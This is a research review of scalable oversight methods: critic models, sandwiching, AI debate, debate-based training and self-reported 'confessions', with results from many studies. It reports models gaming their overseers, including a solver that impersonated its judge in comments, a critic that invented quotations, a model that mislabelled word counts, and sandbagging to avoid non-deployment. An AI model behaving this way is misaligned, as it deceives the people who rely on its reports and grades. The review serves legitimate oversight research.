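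CriticGPT also found problems that earlier reviewers had overlooked. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training answers that one person had already rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, they showed the answer and the critique to another person, who found a substantial problem in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second person gave a similarly low rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison favors the critic because the 24% covers only answers that it had flagged, and because a critique may persuade the person who reads it.

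A separate test on code showed the opposite of the gap found in summaries. McAleese and colleagues trained models to classify code as altered or unaltered. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. A model asked for a yes-or-no judgement can therefore miss flaws that a similar model can describe.

In the most direct test of whether critiques improve human verdicts, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct, without running the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic made no significant difference. The researchers suspected that this version was too weak, because they had generated many solutions to find pairs that people struggled to tell apart, but only one critique of each solution. The result leaves open whether critics help with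 the decisions that people find hardest.

### Sandwiching experiments

Researchers need to know the correct answer to measure whether people reach the right verdict, but help from AI matters most when nobody knows the answer. Sandwiching, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, addresses this problem by using a task on which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Ordinary people try to get reliable answers from the model without help from the experts. Researchers then score the answers using the experts' judgment or an answer key.

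*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) tested a simple form of AI assistance in which people could question a chatbot freely. One group answered exam questions from MMLU. The other answered questions from QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension, with five minutes for each question about a story of roughly 5,000 words.

| Test | Person alone | Model asked directly | Model with the best prompting | Person with the model |
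|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57% | 57% | 66% | 75% |
| QuALITY | 49% | 59% | 67% | 77% |

On both tests, the team beat the person alone and the model alone by a wide margin. Participants said it helped to ask the model for individual facts before asking about the whole question, and to restart the conversation to see whether the model would contradict itself. They were also overconfident. When a group's combined answer had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY.

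Each group had only five people, and the researchers excluded the best performer from each because these two could beat the model without help. The design requires people who know less than the model, but the exclusion also removed the people the model was least likely to help. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which wouldn't be possible in real oversight. This probably mattered little, since their accuracy rose by less than a point between the first and second halves of the test.

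A more serious doubt is where the gain came from. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the conversations and found that people did worse on MMLU when they exchanged more than one message with the model. They suggest that participants may have simply answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. The longer conversations may also just have been about harder questions.

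By a rough calculation, this strategy could explain the whole gain on MMLU. The questions have four options, so a person who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest will get about 57% right. If that person instead accepts the model's answers for the rest, and the model is right 57% of the time, the total rises to about 76%, close to the actual 75%. This assumes that people recognise what they know, and that the model does as well on the questions they can't answer as on the others. For QuALITY, the same calculation gives 72%, below the actual 77%, so participants there probably did something more useful, such as asking the model for quotations and checking them in the story.

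This matters because the strategy doesn't include checking the model's answers. It works only while people know things that the model doesn't, and that advantage shrinks as models improve.

### Confirmation bias

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments using two-option questions on topics that participants were unlikely to know: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine or surgery, and the invented language Lojban. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. Its initial answers were right 75% of the time.

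In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions before and after a conversation with GPT-3.5. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's initial answer. Half of them first read two arguments by the model, one for each option. This half scored 73% and the other half 69%, but the planned tests found no overall benefit from the arguments. In an unplanned analysis, people who had read both arguments did better on the questions that the model got wrong. An argument for the other option works much like a critique of the model's answer, so this result gives some hope that critic models can help reviewers.

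People overruled a wrong initial answer in 72 cases. In 20 of these, the model switched to arguing for the right option during the conversation. In 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer from several of its replies. Catching contradictions would be less useful against a model that was consistently wrong or competent at deceiving people.

The second experiment gave people more time and better evidence. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer and its explanation. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check the answer. Those with the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. The list may have been too poor to help, since experts thought only about 40% of its questions were likely to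 lead to useful research.

Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what a person already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many correct statements, and a person who confirms a few of them may then trust the conclusion too. Bonuses for correct answers didn't prevent this.

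Ten other people researched the same questions without help from AI and also averaged 73%. Their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, compared with 4 to 6 for people who saw GPT-4's answers. Two of the ten beat all 106 freelancers. This pattern may be chance in such a small group, but it would also make sense if seeing an answer pulls people toward it, helping weak researchers and holding back strong ones.

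The two experiments show that people often fail to notice a model's mistakes, even when they expect some and have time to look. Neither experiment gave people a list of specific flaws like CriticGPT's, so the results don't show that such lists are useless.

### Whether the team beats the model alone

A team of a person and a model often does better than the person alone just because the model is better than the person. Accuracy alone justifies human review only if the team also beats the model. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that, on average, teams did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. According to Recchia and colleagues' summary of the results, teams tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI when it was better than the people.

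Later trials have had mixed results. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), specialists used AI to mark brief awakenings in sleep recordings. Specialists working with the AI typically did no better than the AI alone at marking individual events, but when they used it for quality control, they often beat it on the overall counts that matter to doctors. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) cites a clearer success by Woelfle and colleagues, in which people and AI together assessed systematic reviews with 89% to 96% accuracy, better than either alone.

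Sharing one critique among several reviewers can also make their judgements less independent. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a trial in which four people rated a scientific paper using the same AI critique. They gave the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings of one paper prove little, but closer agreement is not a sign of accuracy if everyone has read the same critique. The AI gave its own critique an 8 and found no faults in it.

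The most informative trial used human verdicts only for the cases in which people were likely to do better than the AI. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had an AI system and paid raters check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. The AI searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times, and the researchers used the share of matching verdicts as its confidence. It was right 87.7% of the time, while individual raters averaged 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of the raters. Using the human vote for those sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. That figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the cut-off using the same sentences.

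Jain and colleagues also tested what raters should see when they judge the difficult sentences. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that people may always defer to an AI if it gives them the answer with a persuasive explanation. The trial supports this concern. When raters saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict, they did much better than unassisted raters on sentences the AI had judged correctly, but significantly worse on those it had got wrong. When they saw only its search results and selected quotations, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right, and didn't fall where it was wrong.

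When the AI's help was limited to quotations and search results, the combined system reached 91.3%. Some of the gain over 89.3% may have come from practice, since many of the raters could have done the task before. In a later round, practised raters without any help brought the combined system to 90.3%. In that round, the quotations and search results no longer made a significant difference, and raters who also saw the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence did worse than those who worked alone.

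## Debate between models before a judge

A reviewer who reads only one critique may accept an objection that is plausible but wrong. Debate adds a model whose role is to answer the objection. Two models argue against each other, or one proposes an answer and the other criticises it, and a judge then decides. The judge can be a person or a weaker model. Developers can use the verdict to accept or reject an answer, or to reward the debaters during training.

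### Why a lie might lose

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the method for questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. Two copies of a model each give an answer, which may be the same one, and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which copy told them the most useful true things. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense. The argument that this produces honest answers rests on four premises:

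1. In a debate, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.
2. The judge can settle a small enough point reliably, even if the whole question is too hard.
3. The debaters are about equally capable, so each can find the flaws in the other's case.
4. Training brings both debaters close to the best possible play.

If all four hold, a debater that lies will usually lose to one that exposes the lie, so a model that learns to win also learns to tell the truth. Irving and colleagues treat the claim about lying as central and expect experiments to show where it is true.

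One example is a dispute about how many prime numbers there are in a range. Suppose the range is 1 to 100. The right answer is 25, but the proposer says 26. The rules require the proposer to split the range in two and give a count for each part. The opponent then picks the part with the false count, and the proposer has to split that part too.

| Range in dispute | Proposer's count | True count |
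|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 25 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 10 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 4 |
| 89–100 | 3 | 2 |
| 89–94 | 2 | 1 |
| 89–91 | 2 | 1 |
| 91 | 1 | 0 |

The judge only has to check that the counts add up at each step, and that 91 is 7 × 13, so not prime. Doubling the range adds one split, so a dispute about a million numbers would take about 20 splits. If the proposer had said 25 and given correct counts throughout, the opponent would have had no false count to attack.

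A debate can be much shorter than a full explanation because the debaters follow only the line of argument that the opponent thinks is weakest. Irving and colleagues argue that a judge who can only do quick checks can settle many more problems with a debate than with a single model's proof. In theory, these include every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. This result assumes that the debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power.

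Their first experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole picture, but the judge, a small image classifier, saw only six pixels. When the pixels were random, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing them, it was right 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name a digit in advance and stick to it, and 74.4% of the time without that rule. The liar could choose misleading pixels but couldn't lie about their colour, so the experiment left out the false statements that make debates in ordinary language difficult.

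### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In the dispute about primes, the opponent wins because it can tell which half contains the false count. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe debates between people on physics questions in which the honest debater often couldn't locate the error. A dishonest debater could build a long argument that contained a fatal error without either side knowing where it was.

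Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a number with more than 600 digits. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater picks a number X and claims both that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't say which without factoring the number.

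Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to fool a judge, because an honest debater could explain why factoring is so much harder than testing for primes. The arguments about physics were harder to recognise. To build one, a debater chooses a supporting claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if their answer is wrong. They argue for that claim in the same way, and so on. After many rounds, they have either reached a true claim or collected enough false assumptions to defend almost anything.

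The honest debater can then say only that there is probably a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct. Spot checks don't help much, because a judge who checks 20 of 1,000 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding the one that is false. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate could be trusted only for arguments small enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors.

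Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, responded by changing the opponent's job. The opponent, which they call the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw:

1. The prover breaks the question into smaller claims that together support its answer.
2. The estimator gives each claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks a claim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
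4. The prover breaks that claim down in the same way, until it is small enough for a person to judge.

In the last round, the prover earns

direction × (verdict − probability).

The direction is 1 if the prover said "too low", −1 if it said "too high" and 0 if it said "about right". The verdict is 1 if the person finds the claim true and 0 if not. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Earlier rounds use the same formula at lower stakes, with the estimator's probabilities for the smaller claims in place of the person's verdict.

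Suppose an argument has ten steps, one of which is false, and neither model can identify which. The estimator can give each step a 90% chance of being true and still reject the whole argument, because one step is certain to be false. If the prover picks a step at random and challenges the 90% as too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average it gains nothing. The same is true if it challenges the 90% as too high. The estimator therefore doesn't need to locate the flaw to stop the prover from gaining an advantage with the argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can always do about this well on average, with computation comparable to the prover's.

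However, an honest prover can now lose with a correct argument. To be sure of winning, it needs a stable argument, in which small doubts about the steps cause only small doubts about the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each step has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of changing. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the question is what most studies find. At least a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to change the answer, so ρ is 4. In the ten-step argument, a single false step is enough to change the conclusion, so ρ is 10.

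The method rejects true answers that have only unstable arguments, because it can't distinguish those arguments from obfuscated ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer error, but it could mean rejecting long proofs, in which every step must hold. Stability also affects an honest prover's guaranteed reward, which is 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of times the prover breaks a claim down. When *d* is 3, the reward is 1/256 if ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 if ρ is 10, which may be too weak a signal to train on.

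The estimator's work also increases with the number of claims at each step, by a factor of 2 to the power of three times that number. That factor is 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem that came from an earlier definition of stability. It is not known whether questions of practical interest usually have stable arguments.

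### Discussion that ends in a vote

Researchers also use "debate" for a procedure without a judge, in which several models answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own, and vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) distinguishes this from debate in Irving's sense. The vote is meant to get a better answer from the group, whereas a judged debate is meant to let a weaker supervisor evaluate stronger models. In a vote, no model gains by exposing another's mistake, and several copies with the same misconception can outvote one that is right. The group of equal copies described earlier, which solved maths problems by unanimous agreement, was closer to this kind of discussion.

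### Early trials and the hidden text

Most trials compare debate with consultancy, in which one model, the consultant, argues for an answer unopposed. Researchers usually assign the answer, and it is right half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would score 50%.

The early trials mainly used QuALITY, the reading comprehension test also used in the sandwiching experiments. In 2022, debates of one or two turns did not make human judges significantly more accurate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) found that judges who couldn't read the story were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the debaters could read it. When skilled people argued instead of models, debate worked better and consultancy worked worse. Irving's argument predicts this, since a more skilful advocate is more misleading without an opponent.

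*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) extended the result to debates between models, again with a hidden text. Human judges were right up to 88% of the time. Also in 2024, Kenton and other researchers gave model judges maths, coding and logic questions with nothing hidden. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary of that work, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy on these questions.

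Hiding the story makes the judge less informed than the debaters, which stands in for a future judge who is less capable. But it also makes it easier for debate to help, because a debater can win by quoting the right sentence, which gives the judge a fact rather than helping the judge detect an error. The advantage of debate shrinks when the judge can read the story too. A person supervising a more capable model may have all the relevant material and still fail to understand it, so the trials with nothing hidden are a closer test of the problem debate is supposed to solve.

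### People with strong beliefs

Human judges may also resist good arguments because of what they already believe. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 121 claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. The participants were 34 people with mainstream views on the pandemic and 34 sceptics. Each participant judged a claim true or false, went through three rounds of debate or consultancy, and judged it again. GPT-4o played the debaters and consultants, and it could cite scientific sources and take questions from the participants.

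| Participants | Procedure | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| All | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream views | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptics | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptics | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Rahman and colleagues report that debate helped people with mainstream views most, with an improvement of 15.2 points. That figure is the difference between their final scores with debate and with consultancy. Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points both for them and for sceptics. The difference was larger for people with mainstream views because consultancy made them less accurate, while it made sceptics somewhat more accurate.

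When a lone consultant argued for a wrong answer to a participant who had started with the right one, the participant ended with the right answer only 49.3% of the time. Participants with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6% of debates. People were overconfident after both, but less so after debate.

Rahman and colleagues then replaced the human judges with GPT-4o. In the best of several arrangements, each model judge had a persona that matched a participant's age, politics and views on COVID-19, and the debaters knew that persona. These judges were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for people. Accuracy was 77.3% when the debaters didn't know the judge's persona, and 69.8% when the judge had no persona, about the same as for people. GPT-4o also played the debaters, so the experiment doesn't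 show that a weaker model can supervise a stronger one.

In October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues published *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, a larger test with a less favourable result for model judges. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three turns of at most 100 words. The researchers chose participants so that about half started with a false belief about the general topic. The test had 507 participants, but they were spread over five conditions, and each judged only one debate or consultancy.

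In the condition that produced the main result, accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, which is consistent with 38 and then 53 right answers from 92 people. Consultancy did not improve accuracy, which was 51.3% before and 48.8% after. The rise with debate was statistically significant, but 57.6% is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. By a rough calculation, a group of 92 guessers would do at least that well about 9% of the time.

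Some of the rise may also be unrelated to the arguments. The other conditions all started between 50% and 52%, so this group probably started lower by chance. If unsure people had guessed again, their accuracy would have moved back towards 50%. Accuracy also rose from 52.0% to 63.0% among people who read a debate before discussing it with others. This is better evidence that debate helped, but the increase was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

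In another condition, people read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a different statement on the same topic. For example, they might read about American policy on supersonic aircraft and then answer a question about an aircraft accident. Accuracy rose from 50.6% before the debate to 58.4% after it. Carro and colleagues say the benefit transfers to related questions, but the result was not significant (*p* = 1.0 after correction, with a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 67%). They also note that accuracy was nearly the same as in the main condition, but the uncertainty in that comparison ranges from 13 points worse to 15 points better, so it is weak evidence of transfer.

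Combining several people's verdicts looked more promising. When Carro and colleagues grouped participants and weighted their votes by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Having people discuss the debate didn't improve accuracy further; it stayed at about 62% to 63%.

### Why the two studies differ on model judges

Carro and colleagues also collected more than 75,000 verdicts from models. Without assigned beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite significant. Three other commercial models changed little. A small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. These results seem to contradict those of Rahman and colleagues, whose simulated judges did better than people.

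| | Rahman and colleagues | Carro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters | GPT-4o with scientific sources | Claude Opus 4.5 without special sources |
| People, before and after debate | 63.2%, 70.1% | 41.3%, 57.6% |
| Models without assigned beliefs, after debate | 69.8% and 70.7% | 79% to 96% (commercial models) |
| Models with assigned beliefs, after debate | 77.3% and 78.5% | 51% to 61% (commercial models) |

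Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers compared. Rahman and colleagues compared the final scores of models and people, while Carro and colleagues compared each judge's scores before and after the debate. Commercial models without assigned beliefs also had much higher final scores than people in the newer study. These models had little room to improve because they already got 85% to 93% right before the debate. Carro and colleagues suspect that the models had learned the facts in training.

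The models with assigned beliefs differ more. Rahman and colleagues gave their judges a whole persona, including beliefs about the pandemic, and accuracy went up. Carro and colleagues told theirs to hold a specific belief about the topic, which was false in half the cases. When assigned a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it. The instructions told the model to answer from its assigned perspective but to change its mind if the arguments were good enough. A model that stuck to its answer may just have been following the instruction to answer from that perspective, which makes it a poor stand-in for a person with a mistaken belief.

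The debaters' access to sources may matter too. In the COVID-19 debates, they could show the judge evidence from scientific articles. In the newer study, they had no special access to information, so a model judge mostly received arguments about information it already had or had been instructed to deny. This would fit the pattern in the trials with hidden texts. The human results are easier to reconcile. People improved in both studies, and the higher final score came from those who started out better informed and could question debaters who had sources.

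Carro and colleagues also had panels of models discuss each debate, and the results show why it is risky to treat agreement as evidence. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answers 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. Requiring the panel to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges drawn from five models, but these judges also had different personas, so it isn't clear which kind of variety helped.

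### When a critic helps a weaker model

Elasky and colleagues looked for a way to predict whether a model judge will benefit from debate. They gave the judge all the information the debaters had and let each debater choose its position. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a copy of that model, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. In the consultancy condition, the proposer argued for its own solution without a critic. This is a fairer comparison than a consultant with an assigned answer, which may have to argue for a solution it would otherwise reject.

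The researchers scored the judges by F1, averaged over right and wrong solutions so that a judge couldn't do well by always approving. They also reviewed correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem independently instead of repeating what the debaters wrote.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Change in F1 with debate, in points | Judge checked for itself: consultancy | Judge checked for itself: debate |
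|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120b, judged by gpt-oss-20b | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in three of the five pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. Where it helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. The size of the gain depended partly on the prompt. With a simpler prompt, the first pairing's gain fell from +14.0 to +7.3.

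According to Elasky and colleagues, a critic helps a judge only if it is better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and if the judge checks the critic's objection rather than accepting and summarising it. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge. The judges also did less checking of their own after hearing from a critic. In all five pairings, the debater was better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that advantage alone wasn't enough.

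Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and neither held in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. The successful pairings also included the most capable models. Five cases are too few to treat the conditions as established, so developers would do better to test them before using debate on a new task. This takes little effort if they have a sample of solutions with known verdicts.

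The critic's opening statement accounted for nearly all the gain. When the researchers removed the later rebuttals, the judge reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. A developer who only needs a verdict could therefore ask for an answer and one independent critique, much as CriticGPT gives a human reviewer a critique without a reply from the author. On programming problems, replacing the critic with a second consultant didn't match the critic's gain, so extra computation probably wasn't the only reason for the benefit there.

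A stronger critic has more to offer a judge, but the judge may also be less able to tell when the critic is wrong. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for scalable oversight*, measured how well supervision works as the gap in ability between the overseer and the supervised system grows. The study, as Elasky and colleagues describe it, compared four games, including debate and the detection of backdoors in code, and rated the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess. When overseers formed a chain, each supervising a stronger system, debate had the highest success rate of the four games at the same gap in ratings. But success became less likely in all four as the supervised system grew stronger. Debate may therefore work best when the judge is somewhat weaker than the debaters, but not so weak that it can't follow them.

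### Training against a weaker judge

All of these trials used models that were already trained, but Irving and colleagues had proposed debate as a training method. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used debate to train a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on difficult maths problems. The model learned to write solutions as the solver and to argue that they were wrong as the critic. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not trained further. It gave eight separate verdicts on each exchange. If six favoured the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

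The researchers compared this with training in which the judge saw only the solution, and with training in which software rewarded correct final answers. These are the highest scores on problems that the model hadn't seen in training:

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.63% |
| Judge after a critique | 74.74% |
| Correct answers | 77.30% |

The critic raised the model's highest accuracy by 2.11 points, while training with correct answers raised it by 4.67. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by relying on the judge. The model ended up well ahead of the judge, which could solve only 66.7% of the problems on its own.

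The difference later in training may matter more than these two points. With the judge alone, rewards kept rising while accuracy fell, a case of reward hacking. The solver learned to write comments in its solutions that impersonated the judge. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. With debate, the judge stayed accurate for much longer and the solver's accuracy didn't collapse. On a task without correct answers, developers wouldn't be able to tell when accuracy had peaked, so a method that keeps its peak accuracy would be useful even if that peak were no higher.

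The result depended on limiting how much the critic could write. In early runs without a limit, the critic's replies grew longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long critiques. Kenton and colleagues solved this by penalising critiques of more than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, although even with the 150-word limit the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. A critic may also need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error. Other researchers trained debaters on easier maths problems at about the same time, and found that accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

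The rewards partly explain this behaviour. In the original proposal, both debaters could give the same answer, and neither had to argue for something false. Here, the critic earned more whenever the judge rejected a solution, even a correct one. One version of the prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded, and when it had no real error to point out, it looked for ambiguities in the wording of the problem.

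Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its output to fewer than 50 words. The critic then learned to bluff, inventing quotations and claiming that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply to the critic made the judge more reliable and improved the solver's accuracy, though it had made no difference with the normal judge. So rebuttals, which added nothing in Elasky and colleagues' trials, may still be useful in training when the judge is too weak to recognize false objections.

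A further experiment gives direct evidence on whether the truth has an advantage. The researchers used the correct answers to reward the critic for bringing the judge to the right verdict, whether by attacking a solution or defending it. The critic improved only slowly. When the researchers instead rewarded it for classifying solutions itself, it learned to recognise wrong ones accurately. It had much more trouble persuading the judge, perhaps because the judge tended not to change its verdicts or because those verdicts were too noisy to learn from.

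## Models that report their own failures

A critic or an opposing debater has to find flaws in work, and it may not have access to how the work was done. The model that did the work sometimes has more information, for example that it edited a test so that its code would pass. In a self-report, the model describes for a reader whether it followed its instructions. The report identifies particular failures rather than only estimating the chance of success, and it doesn't change the answer as self-correction does.

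The model writes the report in the same context as its answer, so it may be lenient with an answer that appears there as its own. But it can also draw on everything that led to the answer, including shortcuts that don't show in the result.

### How confessions work

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method by Joglekar and colleagues for training a model to write such reports. They used it on a version of GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model:

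1. The model answers a request as usual, and training rewards the answer for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety.
2. A system message, which carries instructions from the developer, asks for a confession. The model then writes a second output. It lists the explicit and implicit instructions that the answer should have followed, analyses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any ambiguities or difficult judgement calls.
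3. A separate judge model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy.
4. Training applies this score to the confession alone, so it never affects the reward for the answer.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the actual counts were different. In its confession, it marked the word-count instruction as not followed.

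The reward for confessing has to be separate from the reward for the answer, or a model that cheats may score higher by denying it. Suppose a model cheats on a programming task and earns 1 point for its answer. A confession earns another point, while a denial earns one only if it fools the judge, which happens half the time. Confessing then brings a total of 2 points, and denying brings an average of 1.5. If the developer took back the first point whenever the model confessed, confessing would bring only 1 point, while denying would still bring 1.5.

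But if a model keeps the reward it got by cheating, confessing doesn't reduce its incentive to cheat. OpenAI therefore presents confessions as a way to find misbehaviour, not to prevent it.

### What the 4.4% miss rate measures

OpenAI tested the model on tasks unlike its training data, designed to provoke rule-breaking, reward hacking, invented facts and scheming. On average across these evaluations, the chance that the model failed to follow its instructions and then didn't confess was 4.4%. This is a joint rate:

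share of tasks failed × share of those failures not confessed.

A reader may easily mistake it for the second factor, the chance that a failure goes unconfessed. The two can be very different. Each row below describes an invented model that attempts 1,000 tasks, never confesses falsely, and has a joint rate of 4.4%:

| Tasks failed | Failures confessed | Failures not confessed | Chance of confessing, given a failure | Share of clean reports that hide a failure |
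|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 0 | 44 | 0% | 4.4% |
| 50 | 6 | 44 | 12% | 4.4% |
| 176 | 132 | 44 | 75% | 5.1% |
| 440 | 396 | 44 | 90% | 7.3% |

The first model never reports its failures, but it fails so rarely that its joint rate of failing and not reporting it matches that of a model that reports 90% of its failures. The last column matters most to a user who has just received a clean report. It is worst for the model that reports the largest share of its failures, because that model fails so often.

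OpenAI's evaluations were meant to induce failures, so the real model is unlikely to resemble the one in the first row. A low joint rate of failing and not confessing is more likely to mislead in ordinary use, because a model that fails 1% of the time can't have a joint rate above 1%, even if it never confesses.

An average can also hide a bad result on one evaluation. If a model fails 40% of the tasks in one evaluation and does not confess to 5% of those failures, it fails without confessing on 2% of the tasks. If it fails 6.8% of the tasks in another evaluation and confesses to none of those failures, the average rate of unconfessed failure across the two is still 4.4%. A model that always confesses, even when it has not failed, has a rate of zero, so developers also need to measure false confessions.

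### What training changed

In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared confessions from before and after a newer round of training. For each evaluation, they gave a judge model a description of the relevant misbehaviour, and the judge sorted the confessions into five categories. These ranged from explicitly stating that the misbehaviour had caused the model to fail an objective to denying that it had happened.

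Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because even the untrained model rarely confessed falsely. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely in most of the evaluations to say so plainly instead of saying it was unsure.

The exception was sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. In this evaluation, the model learned that its developers wouldn't deploy it if it scored above 50%. After training, fewer of its confessions counted as full admissions. Most of the new misses were borderline cases in which the model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay below the threshold. A reader could mistake such a confession for a report of ordinary errors.

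Confessions remained effective when the model answered without written reasoning, so they could be useful if future models reason in a form that people can't read. When people can read the reasoning, it is often better evidence than a confession. Barak and colleagues gave a monitoring model the reasoning, the confession or both, and in many tests the monitor did worse with the confession than with the reasoning. Many of those tests asked whether a hint or bias had influenced the answer, which a confession isn't designed to report.

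### Whether honesty is the easiest way to earn the reward

A model that learns to fool the judge of its answers might also learn to fool the judge of its confessions. Barak and colleagues accept that both judges can be fooled, but argue that the odds differ. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the judge, cheating pays better. Once it has cheated, however, it can easily show how. Honesty then pays if

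chance that the judge accepts a true admission > chance that the judge accepts a false denial.

They expect the first chance to be higher because a judge can check one admitted fault more easily than it can search a whole answer for hidden ones.

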